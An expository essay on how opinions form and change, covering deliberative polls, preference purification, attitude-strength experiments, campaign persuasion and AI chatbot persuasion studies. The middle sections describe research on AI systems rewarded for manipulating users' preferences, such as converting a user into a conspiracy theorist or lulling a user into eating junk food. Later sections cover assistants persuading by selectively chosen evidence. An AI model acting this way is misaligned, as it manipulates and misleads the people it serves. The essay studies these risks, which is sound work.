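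Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't defeat the purpose of a consultation, because a government wants to know what people think while the issues are fresh in their minds. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. This seems right for a single decision. A jury's verdict counts even if the jurors have forgotten most of the evidence a year later. But considered opinions that fade within ten months fail the test of stability, so they are not well formed in the sense used here.

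The participants' votes seemed to show a much more lasting effect, but the participants had differed from the control group from the start. Just before the 2020 election, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by only 4. But participants were better educated, and even before the weekend their policy scores were 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, which is more than the 0.27 points they moved during it.

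The researchers tried to adjust for this. They estimate that the weekend's change in policy views raised the chance of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or about 6 points among people whose scores started between 3 and 5. The weekend could have affected votes in other ways too, but the 24-point difference between the groups doesn't reliably measure its effect.

Ten months later, participants were also more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to, even though most of their new opinions about policy had faded.

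### Who writes the briefing

Whoever chooses the proposals and arguments for a deliberative poll can frame the whole discussion. Even a briefing with an argument for each side can favour one side, since strong frames influenced opinion more than weak ones in Chong and Druckman's experiments.

As precautions, the organisers in Dallas had opponents check the papers, and let participants raise their own arguments and send questions to neutral fact-checkers during the discussions. Over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is weak evidence that the moderators were neutral, because most people who used slanted writing assistants did not notice the slant.

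Opinion moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which doesn't suggest a simple partisan slant in the briefing papers. But the briefing on each topic could still have favored one side. Participants became much more sympathetic to immigrants, perhaps because the arguments on that side were better, or because some participants talked about undocumented relatives and friends. We can't tell from one event how much the papers contributed.

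If a second team, ideally an independent one, wrote its own briefing on the same proposals and got similar results, we could be more confident that the choice of arguments had not decided the outcome. Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please* describes deliberative polling as "invented, and more or less owned and operated" by James Fishkin, who led both studies of the Dallas event.

Another objection is that discussion can make people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization, and Fishkin and colleagues summarise his two reasons for it. If eight of the ten people in a group favour the land tax, most of the arguments they hear will be for it. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and feel pressure to go along.

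Fishkin and colleagues reply that their design weakens both causes. Moderators cover the arguments on each side, and people give their final answers in private. The parties did mostly move closer together, which supports this reply for discussions like the ones in Dallas. That result is weak evidence about a conversation among Marta's friends, who may all start out on the same side.

The design is also expensive, because organisers must pay for travel and hotels. Fishkin and colleagues suggest holding many small discussions by video with an automated moderator. That would let far more people take part, but they would all depend on how the moderator's developer had set it up to choose arguments and speakers.

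Even a perfectly fair briefing might produce just another constructed opinion. In Zaller and Feldman's model, the weekend gave people many new considerations, which affected their answers while they were fresh and then became harder to recall. Participants had also constructed their earlier opinions, often from one side's arguments, so a considered opinion is usually better informed. That is a good reason for a government to give it more weight, but it doesn't show that participants already held it without knowing.

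### What people would want without error

Few decisions justify flying 500 people to Dallas for a deliberative poll. When a person's choices are inconsistent, many economists would instead treat some of them as mistakes, reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and try to satisfy that preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

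The best-known version comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who imagine the director of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". In practice, this means helping them choose what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control.

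Sometimes it is fairly clear what a person would choose if they understood the options. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely assume that she would rather pay less.

Other cases are much less clear. In endowment-effect experiments, people value a mug at least twice as highly when they own it. Ownership seems a poor reason for the difference, but that doesn't tell us which price is mistaken. In another experiment, office workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they decided in the late afternoon, when most would have been hungrier. The time of day they decided seems irrelevant to what they should eat a week later, but that doesn't tell us whether they should get an apple or a chocolate bar.

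Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed using a formula to correct people's stated preferences for bias. If a patient is unconscious but once answered a survey about medical risks, her doctor could fit prospect theory to her answers, then remove the parts that count as bias, including loss aversion.

For example, a treatment might have a 50% chance of giving her four more healthy years and a 50% chance of costing her two. If her answers show that she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and we ignore the rest of the theory, the treatment is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 2 = −0.25 to her, so she would refuse it. Correcting for loss aversion makes it worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, which reverses her decision, so the doctor should go ahead. If she was just confused by the survey, this may be what she would have wanted. But she may really care more about keeping the years she expects to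 have, and it's hard to see why that would be an error.

Infante and colleagues make the general point with an ordinary man, Joe, who is more likely to take a cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, and ask whether he would ignore where the cake was.

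His new abilities don't guarantee that he would. He knows exactly how much sugar is in the cake and could easily resist it, but he still has to decide how much he wants it, and facts and logic may not settle that. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent person trapped inside a psychological shell. The economists who rely on this agent never explain what kind of reasoning would give it consistent preferences.

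The accountants are a real if less impressive example, since they showed a framing effect on the disease problem despite their skill with numbers. The argument shows that an economist needs evidence for a hidden preference in each case and can't assume that one will appear once the errors are gone. Someone might still have a hidden preference and need practice to find it, as Plott suggested.

Infante and colleagues also criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification as a way of measuring people's welfare. In his reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman questions three separate criticisms: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. Someone could accept the second criticism without the first, believing that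 Joe has a true preference about cake but that nobody is in a position to find out what it is. The cafeteria director would then still be unable to use that preference as a guide.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer a more cautious rule. A planner should respect a person's preference between two options if it stays the same when irrelevant conditions change. If the preference changes, the planner must "live with whatever ambiguity remains". They would also let the planner discard choices people made when they couldn't attend to or process the information properly.

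Suppose Marta prefers a land tax to a sales tax under every wording, but her choice between the land tax and a property tax depends on how the question is worded. Her city can count the first preference and should record no preference on the second. Infante and colleagues call this rule "rather unhelpful", because it gives no answer in the cases where a planner wants one. But recording no preference is more accurate than inventing one. The city can decide on other grounds, such as cost, or explain the choice and ask again.

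### When an assistant can change the preference

Unlike the cafeteria director, who influences one lunch at a time, an AI assistant may talk to the same person for years. It can also change the preferences its developer uses to judge whether it has done well.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

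Their formal model adds a person's state of mind, θ, to the usual description of an AI system that takes actions and collects rewards. An action a can change θ, and θ determines how the person scores the action. If each action counts according to how the person feels at the time, the system tries to maximise

R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + …

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first he hates the idea and scores it −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further showing +100. Showing him nothing always scores 0, and the system runs for ten days.

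| Whose view counts | Total if the system shows them every day | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's original view, throughout | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's view as a conspiracy theorist, throughout | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

A system that maximises the first total will convert Bob, because nine good days outweigh one bad one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-term clicks have a similar goal, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Their argument is about what the training rewards, and Bob's case doesn't show that any real system has converted its users. Carroll and colleagues also argue that many forms of training on human approval can reward unwanted influence.

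A system that looked only one day ahead would leave Bob alone, because −100 is worse than 0. But Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

Using Bob's original view throughout works if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them when the developer records his preferences, the system will try to keep him believing them. A therapy chatbot with the same goal might encourage a patient's unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them.

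Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it often did nothing. They also point out that the same numbers as in the conspiracy case can describe influence we would welcome. For example, Bob might dread exercise, and the system might be a coach who gets him to love it. We would probably side with the later Bob in that case.

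The model also assumes that people have a complete set of scores at every moment, but Marta had no view on the land value tax before the pollster called. If she had asked an assistant about it instead, she would have had no original preference for it to respect, and almost any explanation would have helped her form one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems unavoidably influence how people form preferences. They want developers to govern that influence instead of only trying to satisfy the preferences people have. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to basic values. In their view, a system should try to improve a person's well-being, but only within certain limits.

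One limit concerns conflict between the layers. If Dₜ measures how far a person's layers disagree at time t, the total over time has to stay below some tolerance ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

Here γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant conflicts count for less. In Kanwal and Tran's example, someone works longer hours to support their family until the work starts to harm the family. An assistant could help them find a way of working that fits their commitment to the family. But it could also reduce the conflict by persuading them to care less about their family, so this limit isn't enough by itself.

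Another limit is that people should endorse what happened when they look back at the end. This would rule out an assistant that leaves its users with regrets. It would not protect Bob, who is a conspiracy theorist by the tenth day and is glad that the system showed him the material, or Alice, who is content with her burgers.

Cases like these depend on the other limits Kanwal and Tran propose, which require that a person's changing values stay grounded in good evidence and that the system doesn't manipulate the person. These limits are also the hardest to quantify, because someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation and how much influence is too much. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point, not a complete formal theory.

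Kanwal and Tran are less worried than Carroll and colleagues about influence itself, and they object to one of the more cautious rules in the earlier paper. The rule approves an action only if every possible version of the person would find it at least as good as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran say that following it would often mean doing nothing. The rule would still allow some useful help, such as telling Marta the date of the referendum, which she would presumably want to know whichever side she ended up on.

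Explaining the tax to Marta is harder, because the explanation may decide which side she takes. An assistant could give her the strongest arguments on each side before asking what she thinks, as a deliberative poll does. But in the Dallas poll, people who disagreed with one another had checked the arguments beforehand, while Marta would have to trust the assistant's selection.

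## Whether weaker opinions are easier to move

Marta has never thought about land taxes, so she seems especially exposed to whatever an assistant selects for her. That worry rests on an argument which also connects polls about invented laws with chatbots that persuade or agree:

1. People often have no formed opinion on a question when someone asks it.
2. Their answers then follow whatever comes to mind most readily.
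3. AI systems increasingly supply what comes to mind.
4. So people are most open to influence on the matters they have thought about least.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these three premises alone, because they could all be true even if well-formed opinions moved just as far as weak ones. The argument also needs the premise that a new consideration has less effect on someone who already has a formed opinion. The sampling model of survey answers implies this, since two new arguments are a bigger share of a small pool of considerations than of a large one, but that prediction has to be tested against how people behave.

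### Objections to the premises

Converse's critics would dispute how often people lack an opinion, since Achen blamed vague questions for most of the unsteady answers in panel surveys. Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty also raised a puzzle in 1995. As Koriat and Adiv (2011) describe it, most attitudes seem very stable in daily life, yet experimenters can change them quite easily. If well-formed opinions explain the stability, the first premise is exaggerated. But the stability may come from people's surroundings. Marta, for example, could hold the same view for years because her friends and her newspaper never challenge it, and then give it up after one good argument.

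Unformed answers also probably don't always follow what is most salient. The imaginary woman in Cincinnati who distrusts government would oppose the Public Affairs Act however a pollster introduced it, because her answer rests on a settled opinion about something else. Party loyalty can have the same effect. If Marta knows that her own party proposed the land tax, she may support it and ignore most of what she hears about it. An unformed opinion is therefore easiest to move when the person has no settled opinion or loyalty to base an answer on, which may be one reason chatbots moved people more on psychedelics than on the presidency.

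The premise about AI systems depends partly on how people use them, which experiments can't establish. Marta, for instance, also hears about the tax from neighbours, posters and the radio. But experiments can show that a chatbot can influence people without being instructed to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with a language model that argued for one of two opposing positions or took no side. All three versions shifted opinions compared with a control group. The version that took no side had about as large an effect (0.37) as the weaker of the two that argued (0.38), though the stronger one's was much larger (0.96). The shifts also didn't look like the result of the model simply agreeing with the user, so something in an ordinary conversation seems to have pushed people in one direction.

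These objections narrow the argument but don't refute it. The missing premise, that formed opinions change less than unformed ones, has been tested the most directly, mainly by psychologists who study attitude strength.

### What makes an opinion strong

Krosnick and Petty sorted the features that go with strong attitudes into four categories, which Miller and Peterson (2004) quote:

- the attitude itself, such as how extreme it is
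- what surrounds it in memory, such as how much the person knows about the subject
- what the person believes about the attitude, such as how important or certain it is
- how the person formed it, such as how much thought went into it

These features don't always occur together, so a study that finds no difference between certain and uncertain people doesn't rule out a difference between informed and uninformed ones.

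Older evidence supports the premise that persuasive messages move weaker opinions more easily. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, cite six studies, the earliest from 1936, in which attitudes changed less when people felt strongly about them or considered them important. The result was the same whether researchers measured strength before or after the message.

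Visser and Krosnick's *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* found in three studies that people were easier to influence in early and late adulthood than in middle age. In three further studies, middle-aged people considered their attitudes more important, felt surer of them and thought they knew more. This is circumstantial evidence that stronger opinions are harder to change, because the age groups also differ in many other ways.

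Some AI experiments now also measure conviction in advance. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, then showed them an AI reply and asked again. Participants could not leave the slider at 50, so everyone had to lean one way. How strongly people leaned at the start affected how they changed. But someone who starts at 55 only has to move 6 points to change sides, while someone who starts at 95 has to move 46. If weaker opinions reverse more often, that may be because they start closer to the middle, so a fair comparison has to look at how far people move as well as whether they change sides.

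### Twenty-seven experiments on wording

Pollsters long assumed that a question's wording has little effect on strong opinions. Stanley Payne wrote in 1951 that "if people feel strongly their replies should come out about the same." Krosnick and Schuman found that hardly anyone had tested this, so they ran 27 experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. Half the people in each survey heard one version of a question and half heard another. The interviewer then asked everyone how certain they were, how strongly they felt or how important the issue was to them.

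In a 1979 experiment, question order affected uncertain people more than certain ones, but three later repeats did not reliably reproduce this difference. Fewer people in the 1979 experiment supported legal abortion for a married woman who wanted no more children if the interviewer had just asked about a pregnancy with a serious defect. Support fell by 28 percentage points among people who found abortion a difficult issue and by 10 among those who were very certain. Krosnick and Schuman, who ran the repeats, attributed the first result to chance.

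The table shows how much more each change affected people with weaker attitudes, on average. A minus sign means the change affected people with stronger attitudes more.

| What changed | Experiments | Extra effect on weaker attitudes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the possible answers | 4 | 2.8 |
| Order of the questions | 5 | 2.8 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | 2 | −10.0 |
| An argument for the other side added | 9 | −2.8 |
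| Agree or disagree, instead of a choice between two statements | 4 | −5.4 |
| A middle answer offered | 3 | 17.2 |
| All | 27 | −0.4 |

Only the result for middle answers was statistically clear. When interviewers asked whether penalties for marijuana should be stricter or less strict, offering "about the same as they are now" drew an extra 23% of people with weaker feelings and 10% of those with stronger ones. Krosnick and Schuman treat this as a special case, because strong attitudes tend to be extreme and people who hold them have little reason to choose a middle answer.

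Comparing changes in percentage points can mislead here. In one experiment, interviewers asked whether America's oil would be used up in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25. Moving the "used up" option from first to last raised the share choosing it from 29% to 47% among people who were uncertain, and from 8% to 17% among those who were certain. The uncertain group's rise was twice as large in percentage points, but the certain group moved slightly more when measured by the odds of choosing "used up", which were multiplied by about 2.4, compared with 2.2 for the uncertain group. The overall finding doesn't depend on the choice of measure, because the averages in the table use percentage points and still show no general difference.

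A firm opinion might resist an argument but not a change of wording because, as Krosnick and Schuman suspect, most wording effects don't involve a change of opinion. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, and they may do so even on issues they care about. An earlier question may also change what people think the next one is about, however firmly they hold their views.

The experiments that added an argument are harder to explain this way. One version of a question about police permits for guns added that such a law might interfere too much with the rights of gun owners. Adding an argument resembles persuasion, yet people with strong feelings were no less affected than others on average. Perhaps a single familiar clause just makes it more respectable to say no, without persuading anyone.

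The way researchers measure strength may be part of the problem. Krosnick and Schuman usually asked one question about strength, and they asked it after the question whose wording they had changed. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, took several measures of strength three weeks before testing how earlier questions in a survey affect later answers. On one of two issues, the effect was clearly larger for people with weak attitudes. In another of their experiments, the difference appeared when they combined several measures of strength but not when they used one.

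Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, also tried to gauge opinion strength better by combining measures, but found no reliable pattern. Different features of strength mattered for different kinds of wording effect. Weak opinions therefore bend more easily to wording in some cases, but this isn't a safe general rule.

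### A candidate voters knew less about

Election campaigns offer a way to test whether arguments move weaker opinions more easily. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their nine new experiments also averaged zero. Campaigns were more persuasive in contests without party labels. They were also more persuasive early on, though those effects faded. Broockman told The Ringer that a message can have a big effect in August and a much smaller one by November, when voters have heard more from campaigns and the media.

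Two explanations fit that pattern. Party loyalty may grow as an election approaches, so people resist anything that favours the other side. Or voters may know more by then, so each new message adds less to what they know.

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tried to separate the two during the 2020 presidential election. Surveys showed that voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, who had been in the news daily for four years. In four survey experiments with 113,742 people, the researchers tested 291 messages for or against one of the candidates. Kalla told Grossmann (2022), in the interview *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, that messages about Biden moved voting intentions by about 4 points and messages about Trump by about 1.5.

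Messages in favour of Biden moved Republicans as well as Democrats and independents. This was true even of Republicans who identified strongly with their party, so party loyalty can't fully explain the results. Specific messages worked better than vague ones. One of the most effective described how Biden had responded to Ebola as vice president.

A simple formula shows why knowledge would matter. Suppose Marta rates a candidate from 0 to 100, and what she already knows is worth *n* messages. If she gives a new message the same weight as each earlier one, then

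new rating = old rating + (rating the message suggests − old rating) / (n + 1).

Say she rates both men at 50 and hears a message about each that suggests 70. If she has heard the equivalent of 4 messages about Biden, her rating of him rises by 20/5 = 4 points. If she has heard 19 about Trump, her rating of him rises by 20/20 = 1 point. She is easier to move on Biden because she has heard less about him, even though her character and loyalty are the same in both cases.

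This is good evidence that people move more where they know less, though it comes from comparing two candidates, and Kalla admits that Trump and Biden are both unusual. He also doesn't expect effects of the same size outside a survey, where people don't state their vote moments after reading a message. The study is also about knowledge, which is only one part of a well-formed opinion. Many of the Republicans who moved lacked information about Biden but presumably had firm views about which party should win.

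### Groups that move in parallel

Twenty survey experiments that the political scientist Alexander Coppock reported in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016) seem to contradict this. People read political information and then gave their opinions, which moved slightly in the direction of the information. In most cases the change lasted at least ten days. He found no group that moved the other way, whether he divided people by demographics, by their earlier attitudes or by both. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he argues that people on both sides of politics change their views by about the same amount.

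Weak opinions could be easier to move even if Coppock's groups all moved by the same amount. The groups differed in who people were and which side they were on, and each could contain a similar mix of weak and strong opinions. Suppose 40% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans have barely thought about an issue and move 10 points in the same direction, while everyone else doesn't move. Both parties then move 4 points on average, even though all the movement comes from people with weak opinions.

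His comparison by earlier attitudes is a bigger problem for the claim. People with extreme positions tend to hold them more strongly, so they should have moved less than people near the middle. But extremity is only a rough guide to strength, and modest differences are hard to detect. When researchers split a sample into equal halves, the margin of error on the difference between the halves' effects is twice the margin on the overall effect. A study that measures an overall shift of 5 points to within 2 can measure the difference between halves only to within 4. If weak opinions moved 6 points and strong ones 4, the study would probably miss that 2-point difference.

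Coppock also describes people as taking a weighted average of what they already believed and the new information. If so, people with little earlier information should move further, as Marta did with Biden. Coppock's parallel groups would then be ones that happened to know similar amounts about the subject. This reading makes his results compatible with those of Broockman and Kalla, but it needs to be tested by sorting people by how much they know.

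His findings do count against the idea that political opponents can't be persuaded. A message can have some effect even on people who already have an opinion.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Everyone in these survey experiments received the message, because the researchers put it in front of them. Outside a survey, the people who know least about politics are also the least likely to come across a political argument. Zaller's reception and acceptance model takes both facts into account. A message changes someone's opinion only if they receive it, which means noticing and understanding it, and then accept it:

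chance of change = chance of receiving × chance of accepting.

People who follow politics closely receive most political messages, but they reject many of them because they know more counterarguments and can tell when a message conflicts with their other views. People who pay little attention would accept almost any message, but few reach them. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting | Chance of change | Chance of change if reception is certain |
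|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

In an ordinary campaign, people who pay moderate attention to politics change their opinions most. The least attentive change theirs about as rarely as the most attentive, because they seldom hear the campaign's messages, while the most attentive hear them and resist them. A researcher who measured only how much opinions moved during the campaign could wrongly conclude that the least attentive had firm views.

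A conversation with a chatbot might get messages to the least attentive people, who would otherwise miss them. In the last column, where everyone receives the argument, the least attentive go from the hardest people to change to by far the easiest. This is an inference from the model, and chatbot experiments have not tested it directly.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which suggests they were paying some attention. That attention may help explain why the conversations were more persuasive, but a conversation also leaves room for more arguments than a short message does.

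There is also reason for doubt, because people don't always take in the messages they are shown. Lecheler and de Vreese gave all their participants the same kind of news story about the European Union, and the effects were still largest among people with moderate knowledge. In Wu and colleagues' slider experiment, people sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on.

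The inference can hold even if the least attentive people miss some messages. If people with middling attention receive every message, their chance of change is 0.4. The least attentive have a 0.8 chance of changing when they receive a message, so they are more likely to change overall once they receive more than half of the messages (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). A chatbot can help them take in more by explaining itself again when they are confused. But people who avoid politics are also unlikely to start a conversation about it, so reception is certain only for those who ask or whom the chatbot draws into the subject.

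### Learning and being steered

People who know little about a subject ought to change their minds when they get good evidence, so being easy to move isn't always a weakness. If Marta and a neighbour who has studied land taxes for years both read an accurate report on them, Marta's opinion may shift more because more of the report is new to her. We can't tell from the size of a shift whether someone has learned something or has been steered.

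Suppose twelve towns have tried a land tax, which worked well in six and badly in six. An assistant that favours the tax tells Marta about three of the successes. Her support for the tax starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, based on ten considerations she already has in mind. She counts each success as one more consideration worth 100, so her support rises to (10 × 50 + 3 × 100)/13, or about 62.

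Everything the assistant told Marta was true. If the tax had worked in all twelve towns, the same three examples would have been a fair summary, and she would have been right to change her mind as much as she did. As with a chatbot that agrees with everyone, the problem is that she can't tell from the answer whether the assistant would have said something else if the record had been worse. Because she is willing to change her mind when she sees good evidence, an assistant can also mislead her by selecting which evidence to show her.

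Chatbots persuade largely by supplying information, which is a better reason to change one's mind than flattery. But in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so some of the people whose opinions moved furthest probably came to believe false claims.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one way of telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 British policy positions tested. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports similar protection from a short general warning, which mentioned that chatbots may present information selectively. The paper's two studies had 3,208 participants, and the chatbot argued against the existing view of everyone who had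 a clear one. Warnings about writing assistants, by contrast, made no difference, perhaps because a chatbot that argues is easier to recognise as an advocate.

But less persuasion isn't always better, because someone who distrusts a chatbot may dismiss its accurate claims along with the misleading ones, and so learn less. Marta would learn from a warning to be careful about the three towns, but not that nine others had tried the tax. To find that out, she would have to ask what happened everywhere else and check the answer outside the chatbot.
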